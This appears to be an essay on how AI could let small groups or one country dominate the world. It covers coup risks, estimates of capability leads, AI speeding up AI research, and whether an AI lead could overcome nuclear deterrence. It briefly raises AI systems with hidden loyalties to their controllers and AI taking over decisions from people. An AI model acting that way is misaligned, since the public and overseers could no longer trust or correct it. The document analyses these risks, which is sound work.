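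Many dictatorships become unstable as the leader grows old, because potential successors start fighting before he dies. Forethought thinks coup leaders could instead use AI systems to preserve and pursue their goals far into the future, perhaps indefinitely. If their country had also gained dominance over every other, the result would be the bad singleton Bostrom worried about. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly says that AI could allow states to become more stable and more totalitarian than any before them.

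Such rule might not be permanent. Ten rulers could still quarrel, and most would have reason to fear whichever of them had the most control over the AI. The machines would need power stations, chip factories and repairs, so a ruler would have to automate all of these before he could do without people. If he wanted the AI to follow his wishes after his death, he would also find it difficult to write them down so that they settled questions he never thought of. An AI that interpreted them for two centuries would be making most of the decisions itself, and the result might be closer to humans losing control of AI than to his rule.

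Whether a tyranny lasts depends most on other countries. If they stayed independent and had good AI, the tyranny could fall behind them economically or lose a war, as tyrannies have before. Permanent rule over one country therefore depends heavily on whether that country can also dominate the rest, so the first three steps from leading to ruling matter here too. AI could also help those who oppose a tyranny. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* acknowledges that AI could broadly improve government, though it could also help political leaders watch and subdue their opponents.

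### How likely it is

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November, gives a probability of about 23% that a group of fewer than 25 will gain control of humanity's future. The estimate applies only if superintelligence is built this century and AI reliably carries out its controllers' wishes. The figure combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges around it are wide. It is one writer's judgement and not a forecast by Forethought as a whole.

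Most of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8%. They are less likely mainly because the company's own government would probably notice the danger and could step in. An alliance between a company and its government is so dangerous because the company supplies the AI and the government no longer stands in its way.

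The table treats the routes as separate so that their probabilities can be added. It gives 8% to company leaders alone and 15% to all the other routes combined.

| Change to the estimate | Chance that fewer than 25 people control the future |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| Company-only routes half as likely | 19% |
| Company-only routes twice as likely | 31% |
| All other routes half as likely | about 16% |
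| All other routes twice as likely | 38% |
| Only a 50% chance that both starting assumptions hold | about 12%, leaving out cases where they fail |

The starting assumptions matter as much as any of the routes. Someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely this century, or that nobody will learn to control it, should assign a much lower overall probability to rule by a few people. If nobody can control it, the total danger would be no smaller, because much of it would come from the AI itself.

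The company figure depends on how well governments watch AI companies. As an invented example, if a company leader had a 16% chance of getting into a position to take over, and the government had a 50% chance of then failing to stop him, the chance of a takeover would be 8%. If officials didn't know what the company's unreleased systems could do, the government's chance of failing might rise to 80%, and the chance of a takeover to almost 13%. The hidden loyalties Forethought describes are dangerous because even a government that was looking for trouble and had the power to act might miss them.

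The limit of 25 people means the estimate can also include control by the leaders of an existing government. The committee at the top of the Chinese Communist Party, for example, has had seven members since 2012. If China gained a decisive lead in AI and used it, a group that small could control the future without staging a coup or replacing any soldiers at home. Better audits of American companies would do little to prevent this, because it depends on a country's lead over its foreign rivals.

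## How large leads in AI are and how long they last

Nobody has yet kept a long lead in AI, at least among released models. Most leading models have stayed in first place for only weeks, and the best Chinese models are six to eight months behind the best American ones. These figures leave out models that developers haven't released, and they come from a period when people, rather than AI, did most of the research.

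### What the scores measure

A single test is a poor way to measure a lead, because every good model gets nearly full marks on an easy test and nearly none on a hard one. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each AI model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and looks for the values that best fit all the known results under the formula

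expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a measures how steeply results on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half marks. To move up the index, a model has to do well on several benchmarks that other models find difficult, as a comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* explains. Epoch AI does not score a model until it has results from at least four benchmarks.

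Epoch AI's capability scale is arbitrary. Epoch set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, but this doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Converting points into time is more useful. According to Epoch, the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, so one point represents about 26 days of progress.

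### How often the lead changes

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and 16 more models had taken the lead by June 2026. These 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead among them was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1.

These are changes between models, and the old and new leaders often come from the same company. The website Globaia later used Epoch's data to count changes between laboratories and found 12. Many of the leads were also too small to mean much. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, ProPakistani reported that it had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. Epoch later re-estimated the scores, as it regularly does, and GPT-5.5 Pro came out ahead by 0.3 points. Each model's score has a margin of error of several points. If Epoch counted only statistically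 significant changes, several of the leads would have lasted moderately longer.

Seven weeks is how long it usually takes for someone to release a slightly better model, not how long the runner-up needs to catch up, since the runner-up may have been almost level all along. GPT-4 is the only model in Epoch's data that stayed clearly ahead of all others for long, and OpenAI did not come close to dominating anyone during its year in the lead. But GPT-4 couldn't do AI research or disable an army, so this is only weak evidence about how much power a year's lead would give with much better AI.

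### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models show how soon a capability becomes available to anyone with the hardware. Epoch AI found that the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed models from January to May 2026, compared with three months between 2023 and October 2025.

Epoch's four-month figure is generous to open models, because it counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open model must have the higher score, the average lag is six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at the usual rate. Six or seven months therefore seems a better estimate of how long an open model takes to match a closed one. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, found a similar lag in hacking, with two Chinese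 open-weight models four to seven months behind on its cyber tasks.

Epoch's data also allow a rough estimate of the gap between the United States and China. The table pairs Chinese models with earlier American ones that scored nearly the same.

| Chinese model | Score | American model | Score | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version (May 2025) | 142.2 | OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) | 142.7 | 5 |
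| Z.ai's GLM-5.1 (April 2026) | 150.7 | OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 | 8 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 151.4 | OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 150.5 | 6 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max (May 2026) | 153.2 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 153.4 | 6 |

When Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max, GPT-5.5 Pro was 8 points ahead of it, or about seven months of progress at the usual rate. The best estimate of the gap between released models in mid-2026 is therefore six to eight months. This estimate is imprecise, because the likely range for Qwen3.7-Max's score alone runs from 151 to 160. The true gap may be larger. Epoch notes that open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, probably because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests.

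Amodei thought in January 2025 that DeepSeek's underlying model was about as good as American models seven to ten months older. On these figures, the gap has not changed much since, despite American export controls and much higher spending on both sides.

### What public scores miss

A company may have a much better model than the one it sells. METR, the organisation that tests AI models, measures capability by the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated this at about 12 hours for the best public models in early 2026, and thought it was probably at least 16 hours for the models that companies were using internally. The estimate for public models could have been anywhere from 5 to 61 hours, so the difference between the two is uncertain, but companies do hold models back. Anthropic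 finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Delays in releasing models affect the comparison with China. If American companies kept their best models to themselves for three months and Chinese companies released theirs at once, a six-month gap between released models would mean a nine-month gap between the best models each side had built. Nobody outside the companies knows whether this is happening.

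The index also scores a single model, without accounting for how many copies its owner can run. Two countries could have equally good models, but if one had the chips to run ten times as many copies, it could do far more research or hacking. Within a country, AI companies can have the same advantage over their customers. In thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI improving AI), the forecaster Peter Wildeford guesses that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as an ordinary customer. His figure is rough, but even a much smaller multiple would make the company far more capable than a customer with the same model.

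Finally, a model's score is weak evidence of how quickly its developer will produce the next one. A company might match a rival's score by copying the rival, while the rival has a secret training method that will put it ahead again within months.

### Why followers keep up

Just knowing that something is possible helps a follower. OpenAI kept the details of o1's training secret, but everyone could see that training a model to reason at length worked. DeepSeek developed its own method, released R1 about four months after OpenAI first previewed o1, and published the method. Other developers could then use it without having to work out their own.

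Researchers also take what they know to new employers. After its Llama 4 models disappointed in 2025, Meta set up a new laboratory under Alexandr Wang and hired many researchers from its competitors. The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 with almost the same score as the model that had led the index four months earlier. Meta had fallen well behind but was close to the front again within a year, though its enormous amounts of compute and money also contributed.

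A follower can also train on the outputs of a better model, as Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing. This only works with models the follower can access, and it helps more with catching up than with getting ahead, because the follower's model mostly learns what the leader's model can already do.

Stealing the trained parameters is the fastest way to catch up. In an interview summarised by thezvi, Paul Christiano says that if a company built very powerful AI but delayed using it for safety reasons, there is a good chance that the system, or the techniques for building it, would leak or be stolen. The company would then be in a close race with someone less able to build AI safely, and could no longer risk waiting. By thezvi's account, protecting a model from a hostile state seems impossible once it runs in commercial data centres around the world, but a company has at least some chance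 of protecting one that it uses only internally.

Customers don't do much to preserve a lead either. Naam argues that language models lack the lock-in of an operating system, which people keep because their programs and colleagues depend on it. Customers who prefer a rival's new model can easily switch, so the rival can earn the money to keep developing its models.

Most of these ways of catching up would become harder if leaders were more secretive. A company that stopped publishing and kept its best models for itself would give rivals little to imitate and no outputs to train on, though it would also give up revenue from those models. A large advantage in compute could also widen the gap. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which sets out the possible worlds described earlier, considers an extreme case in which AI that improves itself makes a lead self-reinforcing, so that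 catching up becomes effectively impossible. This would require AI to speed up the leader's research by more than copying speeds up everyone else's.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Anthropic has published more than any other developer about AI's role in AI research and development. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate the share Claude had led, so a mistaken idea of what counts as leading could affect both the work and the rating.

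The share of work that AI leads is also different from how much AI speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude does help with the rest, so the true speedup could be higher, but the index doesn't measure by how much. The writer Benjamin Todd extended the trend and concluded that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might be doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. His forecast is based on only six months of data, and the remaining work may be the hardest to hand over to AI.

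In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but less than twofold, and in September it still reported no sustained twofold acceleration. The private version of the August report was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall speedup was more than twofold.

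METR published its own estimate in November, after the investigation at Anthropic that Christiano mentioned in Toronto. It had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people there for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

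The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests the figure may be lower with those models included because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

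A simpler explanation for part of the acceleration may be that Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI, since a developer that is catching up can copy some of what it needs. In Epoch's table, Anthropic's best released model was about 3 points behind OpenAI's in September 2025 and almost level with it in June 2026. Anthropic's score rose by 14 points in that time, so about a fifth of the rise was catching up. This can't explain the increase in the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, which came from what METR saw in the newer, unreleased models.

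METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This makes it less likely that, as Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had suggested, the jump in capability with Anthropic's Mythos Preview might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that could not continue. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but is very unsure, and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives further reasons for caution: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate real progress, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

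Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining what was driving the speed-up would risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster, and that the information was commercially sensitive. If he is right, Anthropic has methods that its rivals lack and could use, and keeping such methods secret helps a lead last.

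Other evidence for a large speed-up is weaker. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In an earlier METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. In METR's (2026) survey of AI users, its own staff, who knew about such results, reported the smallest gains of any group.

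Counting code avoids the problem of self-reports, but it doesn't measure how useful the code is. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues from standard economic models that this makes each researcher more than twice as productive. He assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before AI wrote most of the code, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Epoch AI instead measured how often contributors to OpenAI's Codex programming tool completed difficult work. The share of working days on which they merged code that would have taken very high effort rose from about 2% to about 8% in a year. This suggests a real gain, though in programming rather than in choosing which experiments to run.

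Ramez Naam is unconvinced that an intelligence explosion has begun. In September 2026 he pointed out that OpenAI's newer models had made little progress on the company's real research tasks, even as their other scores rose. The public index had also risen steadily for two years, which fits his view. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which could be a one-time boost to the pace. METR's evidence is newer than Naam's and includes unreleased models, so it should count for more on what is happening inside Anthropic. But it concerns one company and does not settle whether the acceleration will continue.

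### Whether the gains compound

An intelligence explosion requires more than doubling the speed of research. Each improvement in AI has to make the next one come sooner, even though the easiest discoveries have already been made. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a model of this feedback in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (METR, July 2026). The main issue is whether AI's contribution to research grows faster than the research gets harder.

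Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of its capability doubles the amount of useful research it does in a month. The first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months and the third less than 7, so progress accelerates. If each needs three times as much as the one before, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

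A shortage of chips for experiments could also determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. If doubling AI's capability multiplied useful research by only 1.4, progress would slow slightly even in the faster case, because each doubling would take 1.5 times as much research as the last.

Nobody has measured these quantities well enough to know which case is closer to the truth. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it is not confident in the conclusion. Christiano was impressed that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled despite diminishing returns and limited compute. That shows AI's help has more than made up for both so far, but we don't know whether the next doubling will come sooner. Some of the gain may come from handing over easily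 automated work, which can only be handed over once.

### How to tell whether a leader is pulling away

Even if the gains compound, a company's lead in months need not grow, because its rivals may speed up too. But if two companies started the year equal, one moved twice as fast as the other, and the slower one could not copy its discoveries, the slower one would need another 12 months at its own pace to reach the point where the faster one ended the year. That lead would be longer than GPT-4's, and the AI would be far more capable.

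The best sign of a growing lead would be an increase in the time the second-best developer needs to match each of the leader's new models. The gap in their models' scores is less informative, because it also grows when all developers speed up.

| Time the runner-up needs to catch up | Gap in points | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Progress continues at the old pace |
| Steady | Growing | Everyone is speeding up |
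| Growing | Growing | The leader is pulling away |
| Growing | Steady or shrinking | Everyone is slowing down |

One slow response would not show that a lead is growing, since the rival might have had a failed training run or a late release. If the runner-up took six months to match one model, nine to match the next and fifteen to match the one after that, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The released models show no such pattern. The Chinese models in the earlier table took five to eight months to catch up, with no clear trend, and the open-weight lag rose only slightly, from three months to four.

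Someone would have to make the same comparison with unreleased models, using the dates developers finished them. METR has done this kind of work at one company, and would need similar access to several to find out who is ahead and by how much. Without that access, outsiders could easily think rivals were catching up with a company that was extending its lead, because the company might keep its best models for its own research.

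## Whether a lead in AI could overcome nuclear deterrence

Even a country that was years ahead in AI could not simply give orders to a rival that might still destroy its cities. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and those with a second-strike capability could retaliate after the worst attack the leader could make. Nuclear deterrence is the hardest military test of the claim that the leader in AI will rule the world, because a rival can be far behind in everything else and still be too dangerous to coerce.

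Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argue in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article and an interview with 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence will probably survive advances in AI. Winter-Levy says that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on which side is stronger than on which side cares more and will run a greater risk of nuclear war. By his figures, the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the economic power of North Korea, yet neither Russia nor North Korea gives way on the issues it cares about most. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) concludes that if AGI leaves deterrence intact, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world.

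Aschenbrenner, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, predicts that superintelligence would give the leader a military advantage that "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Hendrycks and colleagues are more careful and distinguish two levels of superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its adversaries in most conflicts but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. Only a state with a "strategic monopoly", which would no longer have to fear those weapons, could rule a nuclear rival. To do so, it would have to destroy the rival's weapons before launch, keep the rival from giving the order, shoot down whatever the rival launched, or combine these methods.

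### Finding every weapon

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. The ocean is enormous, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. China and Russia also have missiles on large trucks, which they can move between hiding places. Winter-Levy accepts that AI could help find both the submarines and the trucks. States already collect more images and intercepted signals than their analysts can study, and AI might find patterns in them that people miss.

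But the attacker has to find nearly all of the other side's nuclear weapons at the same moment. Winter-Levy says a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, so for part of the Cold War the United States was good at tracking them, though never good enough to risk a disarming attack.

The side hiding its weapons also has cheap ways to respond, such as nets over roads, dummy launchers and recordings of submarine noise, none of which require AI as good as the searcher's. AI may even help the hider more than the searcher. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes an argument by Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, that AI could become a "fog of war machine" that makes military deception more effective. Hendrycks and colleagues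 list the same machine among the weapons that might give a leader superiority. Both could be right, since the machine could help one state hide an attack and another hide its missiles.

### Shooting down what survives

A leader that missed some weapons would have to rely on missile defence. If n warheads survive the first attack and the defence stops each one independently with probability p, the chance that none gets through is

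p^n.

If a missile defence has a 99% chance of stopping each of 300 warheads, three get through on average, and the chance that none does is about 5%. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, the defence would need about a 99.965% chance of stopping each one, which means missing about one in 2,850 instead of one in 100.

| Surviving warheads | Chance of stopping each one | Average number that get through | Chance that none does |
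|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 300 | 99.965% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 600 | 99.965% | 0.2 | 81% |
| 30 | 99% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% | 3 | 4% |

The rows with 30 warheads show the combined effect of a first strike and a missile defence. Suppose a rival has 600 warheads and the leader destroys 95% of them on the ground. The strike alone would leave 30 to hit the leader's cities, and a defence that stops 99% of warheads would alone let through about six of the 600. Together, they give the leader about a three-in-four chance of avoiding any hits. This is the best case for the dominance view, because AI would not have to make any one system nearly perfect, but the leader would still have about a one-in-four chance of losing at least one city.

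The interceptors would probably share software and sensors, so one mistake could make many of them fail together. In the extreme case, the whole defence has a 99% chance of working and otherwise fails completely. An average of three warheads would still get through, as if each had an independent 1% chance, but the actual number would be either zero or all 300. Shared failures can therefore make complete success more likely and the worst case far worse. They also limit how confident the leader can be. If there is a 10% chance of an undiscovered flaw that would let at least one warhead through, improving the individual interceptors cannot raise the chance of a perfect defence above 90%. The leader could not rule out such a flaw by testing, because only a nuclear war would fully test the defence.

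The rival would respond as well. If it built enough weapons for 600 to survive instead of 300, the defence with a 90% chance of complete success would have only an 81% chance. Decoys can weaken the defence more by using up interceptors. Suppose each of the 300 warheads travels with nine decoys that the defence can't tell apart from it. A leader with 1,500 interceptors could then aim at only half of the 3,000 objects, and about 150 warheads would arrive without being shot at. The rival could also use weapons other than missiles. Russia, for example, is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could supposedly travel thousands of miles.

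Missile defence has usually lost to missile attack because it costs more. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that an AI lead could reverse this. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the rival can always afford to build more missiles. If AI cut the cost of the leader's interceptors to $100,000, and the rival had no such help, the leader could afford to build more interceptors than the rival could build missiles.

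That example needs costs to fall a hundredfold. Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut them about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would only make the missile and the interceptor equally expensive. Even a tenfold cut would be large. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he uses, production makes up 31% to 51% of spending, and research and administration make up the rest. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. Pimpale expects production to become cheaper too, partly because it includes a lot of engineers' time. A leader that AI had made very rich might also be willing to spend several dollars for every dollar its rival spends.

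The leader would need years to build such a defence, even if it were cheap, and its rivals could watch it being built. Today's American lead of six to eight months would run out long before the defence was finished.

### Disabling command systems

Hacking the rival's command systems would be faster. If its leaders could not see an attack coming or send orders to their forces, the attacker might not have to find every weapon. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to weaken command systems, and also the hardest to assess.

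In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre of RAND (2025) asked a Senate subcommittee to imagine an AI company with the equivalent of a million programmers as good as the top 1% of human programmers. Drawing on a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd, he warned that AGI might make possible a "splendid first cyber strike" that would leave the victim unable to retaliate by hacking, though the victim might still have its missiles. Mitre presented such "wonder weapons" as something to plan for and did not claim that they were likely. He added that in past military innovations, adopting a technology well had mattered more than inventing it.

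Current evaluations, like the break-in at Hugging Face, show that AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in real software. Pimpale cites the flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model has found. But he thinks an attacker probably couldn't hack a nuclear-armed state's warning systems outright, and he expects AI to be more useful for confusing or delaying them.

These results don't show whether an AI could disable a nuclear command system. The American one has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and command posts, and some countries' command bunkers are 700 metres underground. Goldstein and Salib note that the weapons themselves are not connected to a network and can work with technology from the 1950s. All this makes a nuclear command system a much harder target than a company that runs a website. An attacker would also have to defeat many separate systems at a chosen moment,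 without having seen most of them. It could practise on a model of the network, but a test on the real one might look like the start of a war. A high score on a hacking test is therefore weak evidence that such an attack would work. We can't rule the attack out either, because governments keep both the defences and their own best hacking tools secret.

Silencing the rival's leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union had a system, known as the Dead Hand, for launching its missiles automatically if its leaders were dead. But a hack that delayed retaliation by only a few hours could still be dangerous when combined with other attacks, because it would give the attacker more time to find the rival's launchers.

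### What nuclear weapons do not protect

A leader could gain a great deal of power without overcoming deterrence. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, expects large numbers of cheap, AI-controlled drones to decide future wars. Ukraine expects to make ten million drones this year, while the United States plans for 300,000 by 2027. He regards the 2026 war with Iran as an American defeat and blames obsolete forces, even though the United States has the most advanced AI industry. If he is right, the war supports Mitre's point about adoption.

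Ferguson explicitly leaves nuclear weapons out of his account of military power. Drones could destroy an army, or launchers whose location was known, but building more drones would not reveal where nuclear-armed submarines were.

His evidence from Ukraine does show the limits of deterrence. Russia has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, yet Ukrainian drones have hit its oil industry up to 1,000 miles away, and Russia has not used a nuclear weapon in response. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine either. A threat of nuclear war is believable only when a country's survival, or something it values nearly as much, is at stake.

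Goldstein and Salib therefore expect a country with AGI to win wars fought through allies or on other countries' territory. They think that if China won the AI race, the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory but probably could not credibly threaten nuclear war over the South China Sea. Most countries have no nuclear weapons and would depend on an ally willing to risk its own cities to defend them. An AI leader might be able to dominate many of those countries while leaving its nuclear rivals alone, which would give it enormous power but not rule over the world.

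### Whether superintelligence would find another way

Patell and Guest say it is "not at all clear" that a decisive strategic advantage will be possible. To get one, a country would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept, which would require many demanding technical conditions to hold. They cite forthcoming work by Coates, who concludes on technical grounds that even if only one country had powerful AI, it would be unlikely to gain such an advantage. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, the political scientist James Fearon thinks rivals could use countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

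A superintelligence might, however, find something that none of these people have thought of. Hendrycks and colleagues include such "unknown unknowns" among the possible superweapons. They recall that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic power as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard read his remarks and worked out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, and twelve years later the United States had the atomic bomb.

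This is a good reason not to treat the chance as zero, but we can't use it to estimate how high the chance is. Unforeseen discoveries could also help the defender, and somebody would still have to build whatever the AI invented. Goldstein and Salib think the most common mistake in discussing AI is to underestimate how much it could change the world, and the second most common is to assume it could do anything.

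Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast rivals adapt. If the first is faster, there may be a period when the leader could disarm them. Rivals would see new missile defences and fleets of underwater sensors, but they might not notice that the leader had become much better at analysing intelligence it already collected. Hacking tools are also easy to hide. So the methods best suited to a lead of months are the ones rivals are least likely to see coming, but the leader could never fully test them. Lalwani imagines someone telling the American president that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to decide whether to risk American cities on the AI being right.

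How certain the leader needs to be of success before attacking is partly a political question. Many academics think it makes little difference whether an attack destroys 90% of a rival's weapons, because the remaining 10% would be devastating. American policy has long treated limiting the damage as worthwhile, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A government that shared this view might attack even if its AI was far from perfect, especially if it thought war was coming anyway.

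It might also attack because it misjudged the odds. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement, even though AI systems often sound confident when wrong. If an AI reported a 99% chance of complete success and the true chance was 74%, the risk of retaliation would be 26 times what the leader believed.

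In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a government's mere impression that an adversary can find its nuclear weapons might undermine deterrence. The government might attack first out of fear. It might also let more junior officers launch weapons, or build a retaliatory system like the Soviet Union's Dead Hand. Either of these last two steps would make a disarming attack harder but an accidental war more likely. So the belief that AI can defeat nuclear deterrence could cause a nuclear war even if the belief is false.

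### The American atomic monopoly

The United States remained the only country with atomic bombs until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949.

Some people wanted the United States to use its monopoly on atomic weapons while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that if Americans were truly realistic, they would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy.

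The American government tried to negotiate instead. In June 1946 its representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and inspect every country. No great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the weapons first and keep its veto. A United Nations commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet agreement.

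Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Aschenbrenner's offer to China has a similar weakness, though China might be more willing to accept if it was sure to lose the race. In 1946, by contrast, the Soviet government expected to have its own bomb within a few years, so it had little reason to accept permanent inferiority.

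The monopoly was also weaker than it looked. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. Technicians had to assemble each one before use, and only about 30 aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that it could kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

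The bomb did not make the Soviet Union obedient either. In June 1948 it cut the roads and railways to West Berlin, and the United States flew in supplies for almost a year rather than use its atomic weapons. Winter-Levy says American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and did not want another war or to be seen as the aggressor. It is hard to say whether this restraint or military weakness mattered more, because the United States lost its nuclear monopoly while its arsenal was still small.

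Someone who holds the dominance view could therefore say that the United States never had a decisive strategic advantage, and that a superintelligence would provide one. The history doesn't rule this out. But an AI leader would be trying to dominate countries that can retaliate with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union could not do in 1946. In that respect, its task would be harder than dominating the Soviet Union would have been, and the United States did not attempt that.

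The early atomic years also show that it can take a long time to turn an invention into enough weapons to matter. This applies much less to a cyberweapon, which a country could copy onto thousands of computers the same day.

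## Whether a lead in AI could bring economic dominance

A country that could not disarm its nuclear rivals might still grow rich enough to outproduce all of them combined. It could do this without attacking anyone, and a rival that wanted to stop it would have to start a war over factories and power stations.

No country is near economic dominance today. None produces more than about a quarter of world output, and no company produces even 1%. 80,000 Hours puts the revenue of Walmart, the largest company, at $680 billion, or about 0.6% of a world economy of $110 trillion. This overstates Walmart's share of world output, which counts only the value each business adds, because most of Walmart's revenue goes to its suppliers.

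### How faster growth could lead to dominance

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading country in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone. The basic arithmetic is simple. If a country starts with a share s of world output, and its output multiplies by G each year while everyone else's multiplies by g, its share after t years is

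sG^t ÷ (sG^t + (1 − s)g^t).

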